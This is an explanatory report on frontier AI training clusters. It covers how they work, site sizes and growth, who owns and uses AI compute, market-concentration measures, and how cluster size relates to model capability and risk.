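# Frontier compute concentration: is building larger AI training clusters itself an ethical concern?

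## What is a frontier training cluster, and what would make one a concern in itself?

A frontier training cluster is a very large set of AI chips on a network fast enough for all of them to train one model together. Frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, build these clusters or rent them from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The largest sites cost tens of billions of dollars each and draw about as much electricity as a city.

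Residents, researchers and politicians object to frontier training clusters for largely unrelated reasons. Some worry about electricity bills, some about the handful of companies that own the chips, and some about what the next model will be able to do. Not all of these are objections to the cluster itself. To sort them, we need a basic understanding of how a cluster works and how big the current ones are, and a definition of "a concern in itself" that is strict enough to exclude some objections.

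### Why training takes so many chips so close together

In AI, "compute" means both computing capacity and the amount of calculation it performs. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of calculation, and the structure of that calculation makes it difficult to carry out.

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts in small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate which direction to move each parameter to improve the model (the gradient), and adjust the parameters. Each step starts from the values the previous one produced, so the steps have to run in order. A developer who wants to use far more compute in the same few months therefore has to use more chips on every step.

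Developers combine several ways of splitting a training step. In data parallelism, each group of chips takes a share of the batch, computes a gradient and exchanges results with the other groups before any of them updates the model. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers of the model. In tensor parallelism, several chips share a single matrix multiplication. All of these methods require chips to exchange data, and chips do no training while they wait for it.

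*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta handled communication between chips for its Llama 4 model. A cluster of more than 100,000 chips often needs several buildings, and delay grows with distance. Compared with the delay between chips in the same rack, it is 7 times higher between racks in the same zone of a building, 15 times higher between zones and 30 times higher between buildings. Tensor-parallel traffic directly holds up the calculation, so engineers keep it on the shortest and fastest links. Data-parallel traffic can cross between buildings because much of it can travel while the chips do other work.

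The hardware is also packed densely to keep the links short. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes the industry-standard Nvidia rack, which holds 72 chips in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts. Racks in ordinary data centres commonly use about 10 kilowatts.

Reliability also suffers at this scale. During 54 days of training, Meta's earlier Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) gives that figure and attributes 35 of the interruptions to network switches and cables.

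### Training and inference

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests or do tasks. It also happens on AI chips, often the same ones used for training, but the requests are independent. A small group of chips can answer one user while the chips in the next hall answer another, without the two groups exchanging data. Si and colleagues note that inference can run across several machines without communication bottlenecks; it requires a quick response to many small messages.

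The chips also do not have to be near the user. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes on the order of 10 seconds to write a thousand words.

An AI data centre is the building or campus that houses the chips, whatever they are used for. Epoch AI counts buildings as one AI data centre if they are near each other (usually less than 10 km apart) and share a hardware owner or operator, even if no network connects them. Public figures on "the largest clusters" are nearly always figures for whole sites, and the size of a site is a poor guide to the size of any training run inside it. Operators can divide a site among several customers and many jobs, and much of the work may not be training. *The IEA Weighs in*, a 2026 newsletter article, quotes the International Energy Agency (IEA) as finding that AI energy use has "shifted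 decisively from training to inference". Epoch AI also warns that the largest data centre may not be the largest training cluster, and that a cluster could consist of several campuses on one network, though this is still uncommon.

### Three units

Developers and regulators measure training compute by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Training xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 500 trillion trillion FLOP (5 × 10²⁶). Epoch AI calculates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do as many.

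H100-equivalents measure a site's capacity, which is how fast it could calculate if every chip ran at full speed. A site's total is the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets one H100-equivalent at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, using 8-bit numbers.

IT power is the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs, in megawatts (MW), excluding cooling. Total facility power is about 1.2 times IT power at the big cloud companies and about 1.4 times elsewhere.

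Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, shows how the last two units are related. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the first phase had about 110,000 Nvidia chips newer than the H100, and the company reported about 210 MW for the servers. Epoch multiplies that power by 1.14, its standard allowance for other computing equipment, to get 239 MW of IT power. The newer chips are about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the phase counts as 278,000 H100-equivalents.

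By November 2026 the site had reached 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP per second at peak. At that rate, the computation used to train Grok 4 would take two days. Real training runs get nowhere near the peak, and at 30% of it the run would take about a week. A large site can therefore be used for many medium-sized runs as easily as for one giant run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already complete 23 training runs a month the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

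### How large the sites are

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, in Indiana, first on 6 November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 followed with about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with about 824 MW. Later that month, Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which moved that site to first place.

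New Carlisle's average draw is estimated at roughly 750 to 1,000 MW, comparable to San Diego's average of about 800 MW. This estimate adjusts the site's IT power upward to include cooling and downward because average consumption is typically only 60–80% of capacity. The 99 sites in Epoch's database have 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power between them and, by Epoch's estimate, hold a little under half of the world's AI compute.

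The largest planned site is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at about 2,263 MW, with completion projected for the second quarter of 2028. By then, New Carlisle should have grown to about 1,925 MW. Such dates can slip, as Epoch AI forecast in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that the Wisconsin campus would be fully operational by September 2027. In *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, Morales (2026) reports a wider pipeline of 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW.

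Few of these numbers come from the companies. Epoch's analysts find cooling equipment in satellite images, count the fans, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and use that to estimate the power of the machines inside. They check the results against permits and company filings. About 80% of the time, an estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's 1,037 MW is probably between 740 and 1,450 MW. The estimates are accurate enough to show that several sites are near a gigawatt, but not to establish which is largest.

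The growth rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates from ten record-holding observations that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. Its analysts refitted the trend a thousand times, randomly varying the data within its likely errors, and most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, which correspond to doubling times of about ten and five months. They call this an illustrative range, not a true confidence interval. They expect no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which new campuses should bring the record back to the trend.

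The seven-month doubling time applies only to computing capacity. The record for power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more calculation per watt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will have about 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028, on a planned 1,750 MW. That is about 3.5 times the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in November 2026, but only 1.4 times the power. The growth rate that matters for the grid is therefore slower than the one that matters for concerns about capable models.

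### Three ways a cluster can matter

A cluster can be a matter of concern in any of these ways:

- It does harm by existing. The harm comes from the buildings, the machines, the power supply and the heat, whatever the chips are calculating. "Existing" has to include running, since an idle hall does little to anyone. It also has to include risk, since a site can endanger people without yet having hurt them.
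- It makes a harmful thing possible. A dangerous model, or a company with too much power, would do the harm, and the cluster is one of the means.
- It is a visible sign of something else, or a convenient place to regulate.

In the strict sense, a cluster is a concern in itself only if it does harm by existing. Where the fault lies doesn't determine how serious the concern is. A cluster that could be used to cause a catastrophe deserves more attention than one whose only harm is fan noise, even though only the second is a concern in itself.

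Clusters make good signs of wider concerns about AI because they are easy to see. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, calls data centres "a highly visible flashpoint" for concerns about energy prices and the environment, at a time when surveys also find people worried about what AI will do to jobs and society. The same visibility attracts regulators. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes multi-gigawatt data centres as straightforward to track, and reports a worry that spreading training over many sites would leave governments unable to tell who can train a frontier model. A government can therefore choose to monitor clusters without objecting to the clusters themselves.

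### The three comparisons

People rarely say which kind of concern they have, and many have more than one. Three comparisons help to separate these concerns. In each, we change one feature of the situation, hold the rest fixed, and check whether the concern remains.

- Spreading: the same compute, with the same owner and the same work, stands on many distant sites.
- Ownership: the same site does the same work for a different owner.
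- Work: the same site, under the same owner, does something else, such as forecasting the weather.

A large dam shows how they operate. Suppose that a private company has dammed a river above a town, and that five neighbours object.

| Objection | Many small dams | Different owner | Different use of the water and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reservoir flooded farmland | Survives, in smaller pieces | Survives | Survives |
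| If the dam breaks, the lake will destroy the town | Mostly disappears | Survives | Survives |
| The company can cut off the farmers downstream | Survives if the company owns all the small dams | Disappears if the farmers become the owners | Survives |
| The electricity runs a nerve-gas factory | Survives | Survives if the new owner keeps the customer | Disappears |
| The dam is a monument to a company that bribes officials | Survives, less visibly | Disappears | Survives |

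The lost farmland and the possible flood are objections to the dam in itself, because both would remain if its owner and use changed. They differ in what happens if several small dams replace the large one. The flood danger comes from holding so much water in one place, so it is an objection to large dams. Small dams would still cover farmland, so that loss is an objection to the total amount of damming. Objections to clusters can likewise be about very large sites or very large amounts of compute, and people who argue about "bigger clusters" often shift between the two.

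In both the nerve gas example and the downstream farmers example, the dam makes harm possible. The objection about nerve gas ends when the dam's use changes, while the objection about the farmers ends when its owner changes.

The bribery and the threat to the farmers have the same pattern in the table, but removing the dam would affect them differently. The company would lose its hold over the farmers but could go on bribing officials, so in the bribery case the dam is only a sign.

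Complaints about procedure are harder to classify. A town that had no say in the decision could still be angry after all three changes, but it would be just as angry about a motorway approved the same way. Surviving the comparisons is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that a concern is about the physical cluster itself.

### How realistic the comparisons are for clusters

A training run could be spread across distant sites, although engineers work hard to keep chips close together. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States and connected by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. Each site would process its share of a batch for about five seconds, and the sites would then combine their gradients in under a quarter of a second. A 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network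 would cost about $410 million, adding less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres.

That is a calculation, but smaller experiments support it. Nvidia has tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 km apart. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links roughly comparable to ordinary connections between data centres. The method lets each group of chips work largely on its own and exchange updates without stopping. In tests, Gemma 4 models trained this way scored 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training. Twelve billion parameters is small beside a frontier model, so the result does not show whether the method would work at frontier scale.

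If training can be spread across smaller sites, a developer could build much the same model without the giant site, and any concerns about the model itself would remain. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power, because long-distance links add points of failure and each extra location needs its own permits.

Spreading chips across many sites does not necessarily divide control over them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes "distributed" training, in which one central body coordinates distant pools of compute, from "decentralised" training, which is defined by who controls the compute. Epoch's 23 sites would be distributed in this sense, although its title uses the word "decentralised". A single company could own all of them, so geographic spread and ownership have to be compared separately.

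Changing the work a cluster does is the easiest of the three to make, because the chips that train a model can also run one and the operator only has to load a different job. It is also the hardest for an outsider to check. Satellite images show the cooling equipment, but Epoch AI acknowledges that even after fully analyzing a site, it sometimes does not know who is using the chips or how much of the site each user has.

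## Who owns the largest clusters, and who uses them?

The company that owns an AI chip is often not the company that uses it. Amazon owns the New Carlisle campus, for example, but Anthropic is probably its main or only user. People who call compute "concentrated" may mean its owners or its users, and the numbers for the two are quite different.

### The owners

Most AI chips belong to hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The exact share is therefore uncertain by a few points, but both estimates show a similar rise.

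Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs, which Google designs itself, account for almost 4 million of these. Microsoft follows with just under 3.5 million, then Amazon with about 2.5 million, Meta with about 2.3 million and Oracle with just over 1 million.

The combined share is more reliable than the ranking. Nvidia regularly discloses how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, and the top five accounted for slightly over 50% in the quarter ending in January 2026. It does not disclose how much each customer buys, so Epoch AI divides the total using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending.

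### The users

Estimates of use are newer and less certain than estimates of ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) covers five frontier developers and counts all the compute they use for research, training and inference. The last two columns below are calculated from the medians, assuming a world total of 16 million operational H100-equivalents.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 (median) | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share of the world |
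|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10.0% | 3.8% |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported. The company disclosed that it was using 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and a separate calculation from its reported cloud spending gives nearly the same number of chips. Anthropic's figure relies largely on an investor memo by OpenAI, its main competitor, that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only about 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) suggests possible reasons,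 including cheaper chips and growth late in the year.

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use AI chips to rank advertisements and posts, and Google rents many of its chips to other companies. DeepMind could have had more compute than OpenAI or much less.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of their compute, though OpenAI is perhaps the largest user in the table. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that specialises in renting out AI chips. Oracle owns about a million H100-equivalents and mainly rents them out. Anthropic's main suppliers were Amazon and Google until 2026, when it added CoreWeave and SpaceX.

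These rental contracts can bind the customer for a decade. Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). All three suppliers also own shares in Anthropic, buy its models and sell competing ones.

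Anthropic wants to depend on them less. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and manage data centres for Anthropic. Anthropic will still lease the compute. Its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion by November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

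### Colossus 1

In May 2026, SpaceX rented all of its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic, a direct competitor of its AI business. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists the capacity as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, all available within the month.

Three months earlier, Musk had been calling Anthropic "evil", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic was short of compute. It had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, and in the first quarter they grew at an annualized rate of eightyfold.

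SpaceX also had reasons to rent out the site. According to a Bloomberg report summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), its engineers had run into delays and mismatched chips when they tried to connect Colossus 1 to the company's other data centres. Musk's explanation was that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Both could be true, since a site that is hard to connect to the others is an obvious one to rent out.

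Under the deal's May terms, which included some of Colossus 2, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for three years, or nearly $45 billion in all (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). By October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. In November, Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026) reported that SpaceX was making more than half its money from Anthropic and Google.

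The compute deal between Anthropic and SpaceX is much easier for either company to leave than Anthropic's cloud contracts are. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that each can give 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. SpaceX told regulators that it could easily find other customers for the chips because frontier compute was so scarce. Musk also reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm.

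Colossus 1 went from serving one frontier developer to serving another while its owner, location and chips stayed the same, so an estimate of ownership would not show the change.

### Is compute concentrated?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of every firm's squared percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among a hundred firms scores 100. Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

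Suppose that the market consists of the five developers in the table. Using their unrounded shares, the index is

809 + 668 + 377 + 264 + 101 ≈ 2,220,

which is highly concentrated. But five firms of exactly equal size would score 2,000, so any market with only five firms in it is above the line. The decision to count five developers determines the result, and their actual shares hardly matter.

The market can also be defined as all AI compute in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and, assuming that installation takes three months, that about 16 million were running. The five developers used about 38% of those running, and the squares of their percentage shares add up to only about 325.

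The other 62% would add to the index, but nobody has a full breakdown of it. The index would reach 1,800 only if that 62% included one user with about 38% of the world's compute, or two with about 27% each. That is very unlikely, because even Google owns only about a quarter and rents out much of it. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were running, and the five would contribute about 580 to the index, still far below 1,800.

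A third option is to calculate the index for owners. The five hyperscalers' shares of all chips sold contribute about 1,240, and smaller owners add a little more. This is much higher than the five developers' contribution to the index for all users, because Google and Microsoft own large fleets that serve many customers.

The right choice of market depends on whether the other chips are a real alternative. Chips that rank advertisements can also train a language model, but long contracts and a chip shortage mean that a new developer can't rent most of them. The figure of 325 therefore makes compute look more available than it is, but the figure of 2,220 leaves out every company that might become a sixth developer, including the Chinese ones that already compete.

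The Colossus 1 deal shows how these measures can diverge. The site holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If that capacity had moved from SpaceXAI to Anthropic at the end of 2025, the index for the five developers would have risen from about 2,220 to about 2,360, while the index for owners would have stayed the same.

### How quickly the shares could change

OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the world. Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead by supposing that the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple what they use every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3, or a third, each year. After *t* years, it is

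20% × (4/3)^*t*.

This gives 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five.

The starting point is reasonable, as the medians in the table put the two companies' share at about 18%. The growth rates are also close to those of 2025, but one year is a short record, and small differences in growth greatly change the result. If the two companies grew only 10% faster than the world each year, their share after five years would be 32% instead of 84%.

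If the two had equal shares, they would bring the index to 1,800 by themselves once they held 60% of the world's compute between them, which takes a little under four years in the illustration. Even the broadest market would then count as highly concentrated, so the choice of market definition would no longer matter much.

The trend can't continue for long after that, because the formula passes 100% in about five and a half years. Either the two companies slow down to the rate at which the industry adds chips, or the industry speeds up, which would be extremely expensive. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and the hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year. Once the leading developers have used up the available share, quadrupling their compute every year would require total spending to more than double annually.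 Epoch AI argues that this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

The two companies could also slow down well before they run out of chips to rent. Their revenue might not keep up with their bills, or customers might switch to models with downloadable weights, which any company can run on its own chips. OpenAI's internal forecast already implies somewhat slower growth. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and if that means 12 GW, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from about threefold.

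### Countries and chipmakers

The five hyperscalers are all American, so US companies own at least 71% of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies own just over 5%, and Epoch AI finds that their share has fallen over time. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling is unlikely to raise it much. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024, about 0.5% of the world total. Renting abroad could matter more, but it would affect China's share of use, not its share of ownership.

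The supply of chips is more concentrated than their ownership or use. Nvidia shipped about 65.5% of the computing capacity that the five main chip sellers delivered in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google came second with about 22%, followed by AMD, Amazon and Huawei. The same index is about 4,800 for these sellers, which understates Nvidia's position in the market for chips that other companies can buy, because most of Google's chips went into its own data centres.

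There is less choice further up the supply chain. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the main AI chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design. To make the most advanced ones, it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Dividing the clusters among many more owners would not change this, because the new owners would still depend on the same few suppliers.

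### Gaps in the estimates

All of these shares are from the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI compute tripled that year, and if it tripled again in 2026, about two-thirds of the current stock is too new to be included. The shares also exclude SpaceX's rentals, which began in May 2026.

About a quarter of the world's compute belongs to owners that are neither hyperscalers nor Chinese companies, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of this group. Its ownership data also do not show which country the chips are in, and US companies often build abroad. A data centre attributed to one technology company may partly belong to a developer or outside investors, as some of SpaceXAI's do, or serve as security for a loan.

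The estimates of who uses the compute cover only American developers, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) acknowledges, and they combine training with inference. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its customers, so a developer with less compute and fewer customers could have had just as much left to train its next model.

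## Does a larger cluster produce more dangerous AI?

People who worry about larger clusters usually argue that a larger cluster allows more training compute, that more training compute makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model carries more risk. Laws that impose extra duties above a certain amount of training compute rely on the last two claims. All three are broadly true, but other factors also matter at each step, sometimes as much as cluster size.

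### From a larger cluster to a larger training run

The compute in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve, and the length of the run. If SpaceXAI trained one model on all of Colossus 2 for 100 days at 30% of peak speed, the run would use about 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 15 times the compute used for Grok 4. A cluster a tenth of the size would need almost three years for the same run, and the model would be out of date before it was finished.

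But developers also need their chips for work other than large training runs. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and researchers run many smaller experiments to find out which methods deserve a large run. A run as big as Grok 4's, spread over 100 days at 30% of the chips' peak speed, would have needed less than 6% of the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI's actual runs may have been larger. Still, a developer that doubles its chips does not have to double its largest training run, and it might serve more customers instead.

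The experiments matter too, because developers use them to find better training methods. Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of chips for experiments slows progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that extra research labour has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without running into such a shortage. He thinks a shortage could still slow progress later. If so, a developer's total number of chips will matter even when most of them are never used on a frontier model.

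### From more compute to more capability

The effect of compute is easiest to measure in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. As developers use more compute, loss falls along a fairly smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version, with coefficients from earlier research:

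*L* = 1.7 + 1,070 × *C*^(−0.155)

Here *C* is training compute in FLOP and *L* is the loss. No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. The loss above 1.7 is the reducible loss.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0.291 | 1.991 | |
| 10²⁴ | 0.204 | 1.904 | 0.087 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.143 | 1.843 | 0.061 |
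| 10²⁶ | 0.100 | 1.800 | 0.043 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.070 | 1.770 | 0.030 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining reducible loss, so each increase brings a smaller gain than the last. Halving the reducible loss takes about 88 times as much compute. If the largest training run grew as fast as the largest site, by a factor of 3.3 a year, a year's growth would remove about 17% of the reducible loss.

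Developers build models for their useful abilities, though, and the relationship between loss and those abilities is much less regular. Gundlach and colleagues fitted scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and found an S-shaped curve in which scores barely move at first, then rise quickly, then level off. A drop of 0.03 in loss could therefore improve a given skill greatly or hardly at all, depending on where the model is on the curve for that skill. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A developer can forecast the loss of its next model fairly well and still be surprised by what the model can do.

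### More capability from the same chips

Better algorithms also let a developer improve its models each year without a larger cluster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that they multiply the effect of a given amount of compute by 2.8 every year, a rate taken from a 2024 study of language models. In the formula above, a year of such progress removes about 15% of the reducible loss, nearly as much as a year's growth in the largest site does.

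Much of this progress comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods 3.7 times. The largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of times less than Grok 4's training run, and Patel and Han suspect that carefully selecting data matters less for large models. They also think 3.7 understates the value of research on methods, because its main achievement was to stop very large training runs from breaking down. Progress of that kind makes large clusters more useful and doesn't reduce the need for them.

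In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, a model attempts tasks such as coding problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. Their pretraining loss was about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers scaled up reinforcement learning and let models reason at length before answering. Three of its four measures showed the acceleration, but a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools did not.

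OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. Its pseudonymous author suspects that both jumps came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI did. If that is right, the timing depended more on a change in training method than on the size of the companies' clusters.

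Reinforcement learning still takes a lot of compute, but much of the work is generating attempts, which is inference, so the chips do not all have to be close together. Reinforcement learning therefore weakens capability's connection to a single giant site more than its connection to total compute.

Developers can also use more compute when running a model, by letting it reason for longer or try several answers. Gundlach and colleagues adopt a rule of thumb that halving the training compute and doubling the inference compute gives about the same performance. This would let the owner of a smaller model match a larger one on a few important tasks, but each answer would cost more, so it would not help much in serving a million customers.

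Finally, a developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which researchers call distillation. The second model needs far less compute because it learns from finished answers. Distillation therefore lets a developer build a capable model without a large cluster of its own, but someone still needs a large cluster to train the stronger model first.

### Do smaller developers catch up?

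If only the owners of the largest clusters can produce a dangerous capability today, how long that remains true depends on who benefits when training becomes more efficient.

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that more efficient training has two effects. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, which they call the access effect, and every developer can reach a higher level on its existing budget, which they call the performance effect. If training became twice as efficient, every developer could build a model that used to cost twice its budget. A developer with a hundred times as much money as a small one would therefore still reach new capabilities first, and the small one would reach them later. On this view, developers with large clusters encounter new dangers first, and everyone else should prepare for those dangers to spread.

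Gundlach and colleagues expect the lead itself to lose its value. Their model has two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. One spends $1,000 on every new model forever. The other multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Both benefit equally from cheaper hardware, which improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, and from better algorithms, at 2.8 a year. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 3.92 a year for the small developer and about 14 for the large one. After *t* years, the gap between their losses is

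0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155*t*) − 14^(−0.155*t*)).

The gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, when the large developer is spending about $70,000 per model. After ten years it is spending $340 million, and the gap has fallen to 0.09. After twenty years the gap is 0.01, although by then the large developer would need more than $100 trillion for one model, roughly the annual output of the world economy. Nobody will spend that much, but the gap also shrinks if the large developer stops increasing its spending after five years, because the small one keeps benefiting from better hardware and algorithms.

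The formula guarantees convergence because both developers' losses approach the same floor of 1.7. The dispute is over whether a small gap in loss means a small gap in ability. After ten years the small developer has about seven times as much reducible loss left as the large one, and this ratio keeps growing. If the rarest and hardest skills account for only a tiny part of the loss, the two developers' AI models could have nearly the same loss and very different abilities. Gundlach and colleagues accept this and give the example of elementary arithmetic, which affects few tokens but requires an AI model to learn the rules. They also accept that their model may not hold for reinforcement learning, which teaches skills beyond imitating human text, or for contests in which a slightly better player wins most of the time.

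The assumption that both developers get the same algorithms at the same time also favors the small developer, because companies keep their best methods secret and some methods work better in larger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of this scale effect, in which a design that activates only part of the model for each token makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. The small developer in the Meek Models calculation would gain almost nothing from it.

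Real benchmark scores only partly support Gundlach and colleagues. They found that on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best models overall. But when they grouped models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. This is better evidence that strong models become cheap to use than that they become cheap to train.

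### How far behind open-weight models are

Models with downloadable weights provide a practical test, because anyone with enough chips can run them and their developer cannot withdraw them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long these models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

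Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly estimates that open models lag closed ones by about four months. It also finds that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open source, and any such forecast depends heavily on the choice of tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using a single set of benchmarks for models of all periods, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Once the leading models reach the maximum score on an old test, the others appear to catch up.

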